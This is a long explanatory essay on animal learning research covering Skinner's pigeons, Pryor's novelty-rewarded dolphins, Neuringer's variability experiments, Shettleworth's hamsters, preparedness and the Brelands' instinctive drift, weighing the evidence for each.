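Two pages later, Skinner admits that this account is inaccurate in one respect. Once the bird is bringing its head close to the spot, the peck usually emerges as "an obviously preformed unit" rather than building up through partial pecks.

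Skinner offered two explanations. An adult pigeon has pecked at things all its life, so it may have built up the movement gradually when it was young, and someone who had watched it from the start would have seen the missing stages. Or the peck may be innate, with a special strength and coherence because it belongs to the species. In that case the movement developed gradually through evolution, and no individual bird would go through the stages. He mentioned sneezing and vomiting as human acts that probably have this kind of genetic unity.

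Skinner did not choose between these explanations, but he played down the second by saying that such units are rare, at least among vertebrates, and that most behavior develops from largely undifferentiated material. He gave no count or survey to support this. The exception he had found was also an awkward one, the key peck, which he had chosen for his standard experiment with pigeons. Pigeons also peck keys that merely signal food, so the peck seems closely tied to feeding.

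A trainer can shape how high a pigeon holds its head because there is always a slightly greater height to reward. The last step in Skinner's procedure is different, because the trainer can only bring the beak close to the spot and rely on the bird to peck. In Minneapolis, too, Skinner could reward looking, then touching, then harder pecks, but pigeons already feed by striking small objects with their beaks. Food determined what the pigeon struck and how hard, without having to teach it to strike.

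## Dolphins rewarded for new acts

A trainer who shapes behavior usually chooses a target and rewards acts that come progressively closer to it. In Hawaii in the 1960s, some trainers instead gave a dolphin a fish whenever it did something they had not already rewarded, and left it to discover which acts qualified. If this works, reward may be able to add new behaviors to an animal's repertoire as well as select from existing ones.

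The method began as an exhibit at Sea Life Park, an oceanarium where the head trainer, Karen Pryor, wanted to show audiences how a trainer starts by noticing a spontaneous act and rewarding it. *The Creative Dolphin Climbs the Semiotic Scaffolding* (Guddemi, 2023) retells the story from Pryor's 1975 book. The trainers let in Malia, a rough-toothed dolphin used to working on cue, and gave her no cue. She slapped her tail on the water, as annoyed dolphins do, and got a fish, so she kept slapping it for the rest of the show. In the next show, the trainers stopped rewarding tail slaps. Eventually she threw herself out of the water and landed on her side, and they rewarded that instead. After fourteen shows in three days, they were running out of ordinary dolphin behavior to reward.

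In the fifteenth show, Malia picked up speed, rolled onto her back, stuck her tail in the air and coasted about 15 feet. In the next show she tried coasting again, and when that and a few other things failed, she leaped backward in an upside-down arc. Over the following weeks she swam in corkscrews and, while upside down, drew long curves in the silt on the tank floor with the tip of her dorsal fin.

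### Hou's sixteenth session

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who worked at the research institute next door, urged Pryor to repeat the procedure with another dolphin and keep proper records. Pryor, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly published the result in 1969 as *The Creative Porpoise*. Their subject was Hou, a young female of the same species with no performing experience. The trainer blew a whistle during the chosen act and then threw a fish. The whistle served the same purpose as the photographer's flash had for Agnes.

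The experimenters had to decide on the spot whether an act was new. Pryor and Chase (2014), in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*, describe three observers: the trainer, one person watching from above the water and one looking through the tank's glass wall. They were connected by headsets, so their judgments were probably not independent. They loosely defined a novel movement as any movement outside the animal's normal swimming action. The working rule, as Kuczaj and Eskelinen quote Pryor, was that "only things which have not been previously reinforced are reinforceable." A dolphin could therefore earn fish for an act that was ordinary for dolphins.

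Hou made slow progress. When leaping in and out of the water stopped earning fish, she fell into a routine of leaping, entering the water upside down, righting herself and swimming in a large circle. She did this 25 times in twelve and a half minutes, then stopped and laid her head against the edge of the pool. For fourteen sessions, she usually began with whatever had earned fish the time before and circled when it failed.

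In the fifteenth session, Hou tried three old acts without success, went back to circling, and slapped her tail. The trainer rewarded the slap, and Hou did it 17 times. Ten minutes later the sixteenth session began, and she immediately offered twisting leaps and midair somersaults. She produced eight kinds of act in that session, four of them new, and kept producing new ones in the following sessions. Pryor and Chase place this burst on the sixteenth day of training, but Guddemi places it in the sixteenth session, which fits better with a schedule of two or three sessions a day. The experiment ended after 32 or 33 sessions because Hou's acts had become too complex for the trainers to tell apart and describe.

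The trainers did not always follow the rule. They shaped some acts to break up the circling, and they sometimes rewarded an old act to keep Hou working. They also gave her fish she had not earned. Bateson objected to this at the time, and he recalled the trainer replying that she would lose the porpoise without the free fish.

### What two dolphins can show

The results with Malia and Hou show that a dolphin can come to produce one previously unrewarded act after another under roughly this treatment, but not how many dolphins would. Two later groups of animals provide some evidence on that question. *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* describes twelve bottlenose dolphins whose trainers rewarded them for different behaviors after a hand gesture. All twelve varied what they did, some much more than others, and several invented behaviors. Pryor and Chase also mention two walruses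 that learned to make new sounds for food.

The cause is harder to establish. Hou was not compared with a dolphin that received the same fish whatever it did. Such a dolphin might also have become livelier as it got used to the pool, the whistle and the people. Much of the training also consisted of no longer rewarding acts that had earned fish before. As Stahlman, Young and Blaisdell (2010) point out, behavior becomes markedly more variable when its reward stops. Joseph Antonitis let rats earn food by poking their noses anywhere along a slot 50 centimeters long. With practice they settled on one or a few places, and when the food stopped, their pokes spread out again. Epstein (1987), in *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires*, describes another effect, resurgence, in which acts that used to succeed in similar conditions tend to recur when a recently successful act fails. Both effects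 make a dolphin more likely to do something else when its last trick stops earning fish, whether or not anyone is rewarding novelty.

Bateson thought the dolphins had also learned that no act would be rewarded in more than one session, which they could not have learned from any single session. Malia's behavior in her sixteenth show can be explained without this, since she tried her old trick first and leaped only after it failed. Hou's sixteenth session is better evidence for Bateson's view, because she began with new acts as soon as the trainer appeared for that day's second test, before any act had gone unrewarded in it. But this is one session with one animal, and Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, concludes from the original report that it is questionable whether the trainers reinforced novelty itself.

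### Pigeons, two keys and 256 sequences

Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer tried to answer this with pigeons and a computer in *Variability Is an Operant* (1985). A pigeon pecked eight times on two keys, left and right, in any order, which allowed 2⁸, or 256, possible sequences. The bird got grain if its sequence differed from each of its last few, and a short timeout if it didn't. The number of earlier sequences compared is called the lag. The computer made the comparison, so no observer had to judge whether a sequence was new.

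Barry Schwartz had already tried something similar and concluded that reward could not produce variety. His pigeons had to make exactly four pecks on each key, in a different order from the previous trial, and they earned food on only 36% of trials. Page and Neuringer noticed that requiring four pecks on each key penalized variety, because only 70 of the 256 possible eight-peck sequences qualify. A bird pecking at random would fail almost three times in four. When they dropped that requirement, their pigeons earned food on more than 90% of trials.

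That rise in earnings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the task had become easier to pass. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, point out that in the first experiment the birds made almost the same percentage of different sequences with and without the four-peck requirement.

At a lag of 5, a bird can earn food every time by learning six sequences and repeating them in a fixed order, but at a lag of 50 it would need 51. Pecking at random is far simpler, and would succeed on about 98% of trials at lag 5 and 82% at lag 50. When Page and Neuringer raised the lag in steps from 5 to 50, the percentage of different sequences increased up to a lag of 25 and then fell slightly.

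Their most important comparison was the yoked control. While the bird had to vary its pecks to earn food, the computer recorded which trials ended in food. It then repeated that sequence of outcomes for the same bird, whatever the bird pecked. If the bird had earned food on the first two trials and lost it on the third, it now got food on the first two and a timeout on the third.

The control matters because intermittent food makes behavior more variable, even when variety isn't required. Without it, nobody could tell whether the pigeons varied because variety was rewarded or because they often went without grain. In the yoked condition they went without grain just as often but varied significantly less. Other laboratories have repeated the result. Machado (1989), in *Operant conditioning of behavioral variability using a percentile reinforcement schedule*, adapted Platt's method of raising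 the standard to sequences of four pecks. He could then change how much variety he required while keeping the overall chance of food about the same, and the pigeons varied more when he required more.

### What the yoked control leaves out

Nergaard and Holth accept that requiring variety produces it, but they deny that these experiments show that food strengthens variety itself. They also think the yoked control is incomplete.

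The yoked control matches how often trials end without food, but not which behavior undergoes extinction. Suppose a yoked pigeon settles on four left pecks followed by four right ones and gets food on 70% of trials. That sequence keeps earning food 70% of the time, so the bird has little reason to give it up. A pigeon that has to vary goes without food equally often, but only when it repeats a sequence.

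Nergaard and Holth argue that ordinary reinforcement and extinction are enough to explain why the bird keeps varying its behavior. A sequence earns food and becomes more likely. When the bird repeats it and gets nothing, its behavior becomes more variable, as it does in any extinction. A less common sequence then appears, earns food and becomes more likely in turn. The cycle continues for as long as the requirement to vary remains. They suggest calling this process "direct extinction of repetition."

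Some details of the pigeons' and rats' behavior support them. After food, an animal tends to start its next sequence on the key or lever it has just used, and after a timeout it tends to switch. So food still encourages repetition, even in an experiment that rewards variety. Variety also declines as food gets closer, whereas most rewarded properties of behavior become more pronounced. The usual measure of variety, called U, can fail to detect such patterns. It is 0 if an animal makes only one sequence and 1 if it makes them all equally often, so a bird that went through all of them in a fixed order would score 1 despite being completely predictable.

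Pauses between pecks can also make pigeons' behavior more varied. In an experiment by Morris, each four-peck sequence had to differ from the previous two. Fewer than 32% of sequences met this requirement when pigeons pecked freely, compared with about 75% when the lights went out for two seconds after each peck. The pauses would have been expected to lower the success rate, because delay normally weakens the effect of food on earlier pecks. Nergaard and Holth argue that a pause makes a pattern harder to repeat. Neuringer suggests instead that animals have an internal source of randomness, and that memory of their last few pecks interferes with it. Consistent with this, alcohol disrupts trained repetition but hardly affects trained variety.

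Neuringer and his colleagues used signals to make a better argument that missed food alone doesn't explain the variety. Page and Neuringer trained pigeons to repeat one sequence when the keys were blue and to vary when they were red, and the birds switched when the colors were reversed. In later work with rats, one signal meant that food required variety, while under another the rats got food equally often whether or not they varied. They varied more under the first signal, and the difference was greatest immediately after the signal changed, when there had been little time for repetition to go unrewarded. In another experiment, no signal marked the change between a period that required variety and one that required repetition. The rats became more repetitive after the change to repetition, whereas missed food alone should have made them more variable after both changes.

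Based on results like these, Neuringer and Jensen argue in *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant* that variability is a property of behavior, like force, location and frequency, that reward can set at a chosen level. Extinction could still have produced the variety at first, and the signal could later have come to control a simpler habit, such as how often the animal changes keys, which Machado once suggested might be what these schedules really adjust. But a habit that appears as soon as the light turns red does not depend on new failures to earn a reward, so the two sides then disagree mainly about what the animal has learned to do.

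Nergaard and Holth also discuss a session in which a pigeon earned food on every trial at a lag of 5. It never repeated any of its previous five sequences, so no repetition went unrewarded. They suggest that the bird may have been following a fixed cycle, as other pigeons have done with four-peck sequences at short lags. It may also have been pecking at random, since a bird doing so would complete fifty such trials without a repetition that counted more than a third of the time. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing the order of its sequences.

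### New sequences and new movements

All 256 sequences consist of left and right pecks, which the pigeons could already make, so none of them learned a new beak movement. The requirement led the birds to spread their behavior more evenly over a set of sequences that the experimenters had fixed in advance.

Animals can still do a lot by combining old acts. Epstein's pigeons solved a problem by using a box as a tool, and he attributes this largely to old acts returning when recent ones failed, which makes several acts available at once. The same issue arises when language models compose new skills from old ones. Budgerigars come a little closer to new behavior. Manabe, Staddon and Cleaveland gave them food only for calls that differed enough from their most recent ones, up to the last three, and most of the birds altered and recombined calls they already had. One bird met the requirement by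 pecking the wall of the chamber. Pryor and Chase take this as a sign of real novelty, though budgerigars already peck, and this bird had found a new use for pecking.

The dolphins are the strongest candidates for new movements, but the evidence is better for Hou, whose behavior was less surprising than Malia's. The team recorded Hou's sessions throughout, and Pryor and Chase say she stayed within the normal range of her species. Malia did things these trainers had never seen in any dolphin, but she began doing them in public shows. Even her coasting glide consists of rolling over, lifting the tail and drifting, each of which a dolphin can presumably do. At a fine enough scale, any act is a combination of muscle contractions the animal can already make, so a wholly new movement would be hard to identify, let alone reward.

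An easier test is how likely the whole act was beforehand. By that test Malia's repertoire did grow, because she came to do acts that nobody had seen before, and did them a dozen times in a show. The change also lasted after the sessions ended. Once, when a trainer was busy at the next tank, Malia jumped out of the water, skidded across six feet of wet pavement and tapped the trainer on the ankle with her snout.

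## Hamsters rewarded with food for six kinds of act

Shaping a pigeon and rewarding a dolphin for new acts both rely on food making the rewarded act more frequent. This fails for some acts of golden hamsters. Hamsters dig, scratch and wash their faces without training, but of these three acts, rewarding them with food greatly increases only digging.

In *Reinforcement and the organization of behavior in golden hamsters*, Shettleworth (1978) reviews the experiments, published in 1973 and 1975, in which she found this, and reports several more. In the original experiments she put hungry hamsters in an open enclosure that was fairly new to them and gave them food for one kind of act. In the work published in 1975, a hamster had to spend two seconds on the act to earn food.

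| Act | What the hamster does | Effect of food |
|---|---|---|
| Digging | Scrapes forward with its forepaws at sawdust, the floor or a wall | Increased |
| Scrabbling | Stands upright and scrapes up a wall with its forepaws | Increased |
| Open rearing | Stands on its hind legs without touching a wall | Increased |
| Face washing | Rubs its forepaws over its head | Little or no change |
| Scratching | Scratches its body with a hind foot | Little or no change |
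| Scent marking | Presses a gland on its flank against a surface | Little or no change |

Konorski and Miller thought that reward could train skeletal muscles but not glands. That rule doesn't distinguish between these acts, since a hamster uses the same forepaws to scrabble and to wash its face.

### Did the hamsters wash too rarely?

Face washing might have failed to increase because the hamsters did it so rarely that food seldom followed it. Similarly, Skinner's three rats that hardly ever pressed the lever had learned nothing after three hours.

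Shettleworth checked this in a later experiment with 12 hamsters. She tested them in their home cages, where they always had food, and used sunflower seeds as the reinforcer. After three sessions of free seeds, four hamsters earned seeds for open rearing, four for scrabbling and four for face washing. An observer held down a key while the hamster performed its act, and the hamster earned a seed for each accumulated second. Once a hamster had earned 50 seeds in a 20-minute session, the requirement went up, eventually to an average of five seconds per seed.

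Before seeds depended on their behavior, the hamsters spent about as much time scrabbling as washing their faces, and more time rearing. Once rewarded, scrabbling and rearing rose immediately to high levels, while face washing increased slightly and gradually. The hamsters rewarded for rearing or scrabbling usually collected 90 to 100 seeds or more per session, even as the requirement rose. Three of the four hamsters rewarded for face washing stayed at the one-second requirement for all nine sessions, although about fifty seconds of washing in one session would have been enough to advance.

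Only four hamsters were rewarded for each act, and one of those rewarded for scrabbling lost interest in seeds and spent most of its last sessions sleeping and grooming in its nest. But after the first rewarded session, every hamster rewarded for rearing spent more time on its act than any hamster rewarded for face washing. Scrabbling and face washing started at similar levels, so their initial frequency cannot explain why scrabbling rose so much more.

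Another possibility is that face washing needs something to set it off, such as dirt or water on the fur, and that a clean, dry hamster has no reason to continue. Konorski had described dogs and cats that learned to groom for food. Experimenters first used a suitable stimulus to make them groom, and eventually the animals groomed without it. Shettleworth tried something similar with five hamsters, spraying them with a fine mist from a house-plant sprayer every five minutes. This time the reinforcer was strips of paper for their nests.

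The spray raised face washing to about the levels at which rearing and scrabbling had started in an earlier experiment with nest paper. Rewarding washing with paper did not raise it further. When she alternated sessions with and without spray, the hamsters usually washed less without it. Two of the five learned to quickly stop washing and collect their paper, so she did not rule out that nest paper can reinforce face washing.

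This is good evidence that a low operant level was not the only problem. It is less decisive about whether hamsters can learn to groom as Konorski's dogs and cats did, because those animals worked for food and these hamsters worked for paper. Paper was a weaker reinforcer than seeds in these experiments, so a hungry, wet hamster working for food might have done better.

### Hunger and expected food

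In the original experiments, food reinforced the same acts that hunger promoted. Hungry hamsters did more open rearing and scrabbling than well-fed ones, and less face washing. Shettleworth therefore considered whether food had strengthened the hamsters' own food-seeking acts. A Macmillan textbook gives a simple version of this explanation, in which digging and rearing are easy to reward with food because hamsters naturally use them to find it.

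Another possible explanation is that the hamsters learned that washing brought food, but hunger and unfamiliar surroundings kept them from washing much. Both conditions suppress grooming, and both were present in the original experiments. Black and Young had found something similar in rats, which drank to avoid a shock only when they were thirsty or the water was sweet.

In the experiment with seeds, the hamsters were at home and well fed, so neither condition applied, but face washing still hardly increased. Shettleworth found the same pattern in another 12 hamsters rewarded with nest paper instead of food. Hamsters rewarded for rearing or scrabbling generally collected 50 or more strips a session, but those rewarded for face washing averaged fewer than five, although they had been collecting 20 to 30 when the paper was free.

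The paper experiment put face washing at some disadvantage, since hamsters usually washed in the nest, at the far end of the cage from the dispenser. But together with the seed experiment, it shows that a hamster does not have to be hungry, or working for food, for rearing and scrabbling to be easier to reward. Free seeds did not increase either act, so the hamsters were not simply doing more of what seeds provoked.

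But those seeds came at irregular intervals, and a hamster may behave differently when it can tell that food is due. In *Behavior adaptation to fixed-interval and fixed-time food delivery in golden hamster*, Anderson and Shettleworth (1977) gave hamsters food at regular intervals. Some acts, which they called terminal behaviors, became more likely as the next feeding approached. Others peaked earlier in the interval, when the hamsters left the feeder and did what they would normally do in that enclosure. Each act fell into the same one of these two groups whether or not the hamsters had to press a lever for the food.

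Later hamster experiments linked this timing to how easily an act could be reinforced. The reinforcer was electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region where stimulation also made the animals eat or hoard. Digging and scrabbling increased greatly when followed by stimulation, while face washing, scratching and scent marking changed relatively little. Scent marking remained hard to reinforce even in surroundings that encouraged it. When hamsters received stimulation every 30 seconds regardless of what they did, the terminal behaviors were acts that had been easy to reinforce and did not include face washing.

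The best predictor of whether reward will increase an act may therefore be whether hamsters do it when they expect a reward soon. This explanation fits the results with well-fed animals better than hunger does. It would also explain the results with nest paper as the reward if hamsters behave similarly when they expect paper, but the experiments that delivered rewards regularly used food and brain stimulation, not paper.

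### Shorter and shorter washing

The hamsters rewarded with seeds did learn something about face washing. At first they often finished a long wash before collecting the seed, so the food came late and probably had less effect. Over the sessions they collected seeds sooner and washed in shorter bouts. Most came to wash many times, for less than a second each, while standing near the feeder. They still groomed normally in their nests, and seldom stopped to get a seed.

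The delay in collecting seeds can explain part of the face washers' slow start. But face washing still did not increase much after these hamsters came to collect their seeds as quickly as the other groups had at the start of training. On the first day without seeds, when nothing interrupted them, their washes were still shorter than before training, so they had not only learned to stop when a seed arrived.

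Total washing time may understate how much a hamster has learned if its washes are brief, token ones. This is a particular problem in the 1975 experiments, where many washes became much shorter than the required two seconds. In the seed experiment, short washes still counted toward the required one second of washing, so a hamster could have earned plenty of food by making many of them. But the number of washes rose only gradually, while the number of rears and scrabbles jumped. Token washing therefore explains some of the shortfall in washing time, but not most of the difference between the acts.

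Shettleworth suggested that Pavlovian conditioning counteracted the effect of the reward. If food regularly follows washing, starting to wash becomes a signal for food, and the hamster's expectation of food interrupts the washing. This would explain why the washes became too short to earn a seed by themselves. It also fits the finding that hamsters did not wash their faces just before a regular reward.

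This explanation has two difficulties. Free seeds did not reduce face washing, so an occasional seed does not suppress it in general, although strongly expecting one while washing still might. In the first paper experiment, washing for paper did not increase, even though it did not get shorter either. Shettleworth therefore left open whether the hamsters also had trouble associating washing with its consequences.

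She considered calling grooming "involuntary" too, but thought the word did little more than label the results. In her punishment experiments, an unpleasant consequence affected face washing and scrabbling more than open rearing. So an act that is hard to increase with food can still be easy to reduce, and a single scale from voluntary to involuntary cannot describe both results.

### Running from shock

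The idea of food-seeking acts was modeled on an argument about fear that the American psychologist Robert Bolles made in 1970. In an avoidance experiment, an animal can prevent a shock by doing something in time. Rats readily learn to run from the place where the shock comes. They also quickly learn to press a lever for food, but they have much more trouble learning to press one to prevent a shock. *Decline of old assumptions* notes that pigeons have a similar problem with pecking a key to avoid shock.

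Bolles argued that fear limits an animal to a few innate reactions, mainly fleeing, freezing and fighting, which he called species-specific defense reactions. A wild animal that had to learn by trial and error to escape a predator would probably die before it learned. Rats are easy to train to run from shock because they are already inclined to run when frightened. Frightened rats don't usually press levers, and a rat that freezes won't explore the lever at all.

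Rats and hamsters can still learn to press a lever to postpone shock, so the limit is not absolute. Their difficulty with lever pressing may also differ from the hamsters' difficulty with washing. Fear can lower the operant level of lever pressing until there is little to reinforce, and a trainer could try to fix this by shaping. The hamsters, however, already washed their faces, and more washing did not solve the problem.

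Freezing is a closer parallel. Bolles and Riley compared rats with yoked controls and reported in 1973 that freezing depended on the timing of shocks, and that making shocks depend on freezing mattered only insofar as it changed that timing. Frightened rats freeze often, but the consequences of freezing seem to have little direct control over it.

### What "preparedness" explains

Martin Seligman argued more broadly in 1970 that evolution has prepared animals to associate some events with each other and left them unprepared or "contraprepared" for others. Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls getting sick about six hours after eating steak with béarnaise sauce. Even though he found out that stomach flu was going around, the sauce tasted foul to him from then on, while the steak and the plates did not put him off.

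Preparedness is the idea that how easily an animal learns depends on which two events are paired. An animal may easily learn to associate a taste with illness but find it hard to associate the same taste with pain. The older assumption was that animals could associate any signal or act with any consequence about equally well.

Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness* explains that an association's place on the preparedness scale depends on how much training it takes to learn. If hamsters are called contraprepared to wash their faces for food because they learn it poorly, contrapreparedness cannot explain why they learn it poorly. Seligman recalled that even the younger researchers who liked the claim found it "a bit ill-defined". He considered the paper a failure because researchers cited it without studying how associations differ across species and their ways of life.

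In an experiment that John Garcia and Robert Koelling published in 1966, rats licked a spout that gave sweetened water and also set off a light and noise. Some rats were then made ill and others got a shock. The ill rats mainly avoided the taste, while the shocked ones mainly avoided the light and noise. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that this reversal rules out the simple explanations that tastes are generally easier to learn about or that illness is generally a stronger event.

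It did not rule out a third explanation, that shock temporarily makes rats wary of lights and noises, and illness makes them wary of tastes. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist. They then exposed each rat once to either a light or a sweet taste, followed by illness or shock, and gave it the other of those two a day later, so that every rat had been both ill and shocked before the test. The rats almost completely avoided a light that had preceded shock or a taste that had preceded illness, but showed no sign of learning the other two pairings.

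In the hamster experiments, food, seeds and paper all increased rearing and scrabbling more easily than face washing, so face washing may just be hard to increase with any reward. To show that the pairing of act and reward matters, the experiments would have needed a reward that increased face washing more than scrabbling, and they had none. The punishment results suggest that the kind of consequence matters, but they compare increasing an act with suppressing it.

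Researchers can avoid the circularity by predicting which acts will be easy to reinforce before trying to reinforce them. The experimenters who used brain stimulation did this once. Wall rearing, in which a hamster stands with a forepaw against the wall, was a terminal behavior when stimulation came every 30 seconds whatever the hamster did. The experimenters correctly predicted that hamsters would do a lot of wall rearing to earn stimulation. The prediction was fairly safe because open rearing, a similar act, was already known to be easy to reinforce.

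## The Brelands' raccoons, pigs and chickens: instinctive drift

Shettleworth's hamsters never washed their faces much more when washing earned them food. Keller and Marian Breland, in contrast, trained animals that learned their tasks, often quickly, and earned food by performing them, but later got worse at them.

Keller Breland was one of two students who helped Skinner teach a pigeon to bowl. He met Marian Kruse, a psychology student, in Skinner's laboratory at the University of Minnesota, and they married in 1941. According to the University of Central Arkansas' *Keller Breland*, they bought a small farm and started the business that became Animal Behavior Enterprises. An early customer was the animal-feed division of General Mills, whose salesmen toured feed stores with chickens that danced, played the piano and laid wooden eggs. The Brelands taught the salesmen to give the birds their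 food. Coin-operated animal shows followed, and in 1955 the couple opened a permanent exhibit, the IQ Zoo, in Hot Springs, Arkansas.

Time's *I.Q. Zoo* reported that Keller Breland thought the best way to train most animals was to reward them immediately with food, over and over. In 1951, in their first paper for other psychologists, the Brelands wrote that principles from the laboratory could control the behavior of a wide range of species outside it.

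Ten years later they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales, and they wrote a second paper, this one about their failures. Its title, *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, reversed that of Skinner's 1938 book. Breland and Breland (1961) described five cases in detail and called the pattern they saw in them instinctive drift.

### Pigs and a raccoon with coins

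The Brelands trained pigs to put large wooden coins in a piggy bank. They started with one coin close to the bank, then moved the coins several feet away and required four or five deposits for each feeding. The pigs learned this very quickly. At first, a pig would eagerly pick up a coin, carry it straight to the bank and run back for the next one.

Over weeks or months, the pig slowed down. It might still run to each coin, but on the way back it dropped the coin, pushed it along with its snout, picked it up, tossed it in the air and dropped it again. Pigs look for food in the ground by pushing and digging with their snouts, which is called rooting. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

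The Brelands first suspected that the pig was not hungry enough to work properly, so they made it much hungrier. The rooting grew stronger anyway, and the pig eventually worked so slowly that it did not get enough to eat in a day.

The Brelands had planned a similar display with a tame raccoon that had a good appetite. It easily learned to pick up a coin for food. But when they gave it a five-inch metal box and required it to drop the coin inside, it rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When they required two coins, the raccoon rubbed them together and dipped them into the box, sometimes for minutes. The rubbing got worse with time, and they abandoned the display.

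Skinner had more success with a similar task. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), he describes a rat that fetched a marble from a rack, carried it to a tube standing two inches above the floor and dropped it in. He first gave the rat food whenever it made a marble roll over any edge of the cage floor. Then the marble had to go over one side, and then over a small section of that side, which he gradually raised and narrowed into a tube. In a note in the same book, he adds that it is hard to teach a rat to let go of an object by rewarding it for letting go.

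The raccoon's early difficulty may therefore have been partly due to the order of its training. The Brelands first gave it food for picking up a coin and only later for releasing one, whereas Skinner's rat got food for making marbles fall from the beginning. This would explain why the raccoon held on to the coins, but not why it rubbed them or why the rubbing increased.

### Chickens with capsules and a baseball

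In another exhibit, a chicken sold toys. When a light came on, the bird pulled a rubber loop, and an oval plastic capsule with a toy inside rolled down a 16-inch slide. One or two sharp pecks knocked the capsule off the end to the customer, and an automatic feeder then gave the chicken food.

Most chickens learned this quickly, but about 20% failed. After pecking a few capsules off the slide, these birds began to grab the capsules, drag them back into the cage and pound them on the floor. A bird got no food for a capsule it had dragged in, yet some birds dragged in more than half of their capsules.

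The Brelands noticed that the chickens almost never grabbed and shook the capsules until the capsules started to roll. They first trained the chickens with stationary capsules, which the birds reliably pecked off the slide. Then they taught the birds to pull the loop, and when the capsules came rolling toward them, the Brelands write, "most chickens" started to grab and shake them. That is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 20%. Perhaps most birds grabbed at a few capsules and then went back to pecking, or perhaps "most" refers only to the birds that eventually failed.

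The Brelands trained other chickens to play baseball. A bird stood in a cage about four feet long beside a miniature field and pulled a loop to swing a small bat. If the ball got past the toy players and hit the back fence, a feeder at the other end of the cage operated, and the chicken ran back to eat. This worked well until the Brelands took the cage away to photograph the act. As soon as the ball moved, the well-trained chickens became wildly excited, jumped onto the field and chased the ball, pecking it in every direction, sometimes off the field and across the floor. The Brelands had to put the cage back. The chickens had never been able to reach the ball before, so nobody could have rewarded them for pecking it.

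"Drift" is a slightly misleading word for what these chickens did, because their behavior changed immediately. The tendency to chase the ball may have developed earlier, while the cage prevented them from acting on it. During training, food had often arrived after the ball moved, and animals sometimes peck at things that merely signal food.

### The dancing chicken

The Brelands also tried to train chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds before being fed. More than half of the birds started scratching at the platform, and they scratched more persistently as the required time grew longer. About a quarter developed other habits, such as pecking at spots.

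This time the Brelands changed the exhibit to suit the birds. In the new version, a bantam chicken pulled a loop that started a four-note tune, then stepped onto a disc and scratched at it about twice a second for 15 seconds, until the feeder operated. To the audience, the chicken seemed to be dancing to a jukebox it had turned on. A chicken could make more than 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour working day. At 30 scratches per dance, that is more than 330 dances, or about one every half minute.

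The dancing chicken is the weakest evidence for drift among the five cases. A chicken can scratch while standing on a disc, so the scratching neither replaced the trained act nor delayed the food. The scratching could also have been reinforced by accident, since the bird was often scratching when the food arrived. The Brelands conceded this, and said they put the case first to interest readers who liked such explanations. Accidental reinforcement alone does not explain why so many birds settled on scratching, but chickens scratch for food anyway.

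### What reward should have prevented

The other four cases are harder to explain by reward. The table compares all five.

| Animal | What earned food | What the animal came to do | Effect on its food | How many did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | Carrying four or five coins to a bank | Dropped, rooted and tossed the coins | Long delays, and in the end too little food | "Pig after pig" |
| Raccoon | Dropping two coins into a box | Rubbed and dipped the coins | Delays of seconds or minutes | One animal |
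| Chickens with capsules | Pecking a capsule off a slide | Dragged capsules in and pounded them | No food for those capsules | About 20% |
| Chickens with a ball | Batting a ball to the back fence | Chased and pecked the ball | No food for chasing | No figure |
| Chickens on a platform | Standing for 12 to 15 seconds | Scratched the platform | None | Over 50% |

The pigs and both kinds of performing chicken had clearly learned their tasks, since they had done them repeatedly and earned food. It is less clear whether the raccoon had. It dropped single coins into the box, though slowly, and apparently never became good at depositing two.

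The pigs could also still earn food, so this was not ordinary extinction. A pig that carried its coins directly to the bank would have been fed as promptly as before, but by rooting it did more work and waited longer. This contradicted the "law of least effort", accepted by many psychologists of the time, according to which an animal with several ways to get the same reward comes to use the easiest.

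More hunger should also have helped if the pig was dawdling because it didn't much want the food. But if pigs root because that is how they find food when hungry, a hungrier pig might root more.

Accidental reinforcement might account for some of what the pigs and the raccoon did. A pig that rooted a coin along the floor still got food once it had deposited enough coins, so food did sometimes follow rooting. The pigs may also have slowed further because rooting delayed the food, and delayed food would have done less to keep them carrying coins. Neither process explains very well why a pig already being fed for carrying coins quickly would start rooting, or why rooting would replace the faster method.

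The capsule chickens are the best evidence against the idea that food strengthens whichever act it follows most closely. A chicken that dragged a capsule into its cage could not knock that capsule off the slide, so dragging prevented the food. At most, food came some time later, when the bird knocked another capsule off the slide. Pecking brought food right away, so if the idea were right, the birds should have pecked more and dragged less.

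### The principle and three assumptions

The Brelands summed up their principle as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior." In their fuller version, this happens when an animal has strong instinctive behaviors "in the area of" the act it has learned. As training continues, the instinctive behavior increasingly displaces the learned one, even if this delays the food or prevents the animal from getting it.

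A trainer would have trouble using instinctive drift to make predictions. The Brelands did not say how to measure the strength of an instinctive behavior before it interferes, or how similar it has to be to the trained act. Calling rooting strong because it displaced coin-carrying would be circular, like calling hamsters contraprepared to wash their faces for food. The trainer could avoid this by observing how a hungry, untrained pig handles small objects, and then predicting which tasks will break down.

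The Brelands also identified instinctive behaviors by their resemblance to natural ways of getting food. Chickens scratch the ground before they eat, and hammering might break open a seed pod or kill a grub. A raccoon's rubbing and dipping might remove the shell of a crayfish. These interpretations are plausible, but the Brelands didn't report how their animals had grown up or what they had already learned about food. Pavlov's milk-fed puppies did not salivate at meat until they had eaten it, so a response that looks instinctive may be learned. For the Brelands' main claim, it hardly matters whether a pig is born rooting or learns it as a piglet, as long as it has the habit before training and uses it to get food. They rejected "species-specific" as a "sanitized misnomer" for instinctive, because several species may share an instinctive act.

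From these cases the Brelands drew a broad conclusion about their own field. They argued that behaviorists, the psychologists who tried to explain behavior without appealing to instinct or the mind, had brought in three hidden assumptions:

- An animal comes to the laboratory as a virtual blank slate.
- Differences between species are insignificant.
- All responses are about equally easy to condition to all stimuli.

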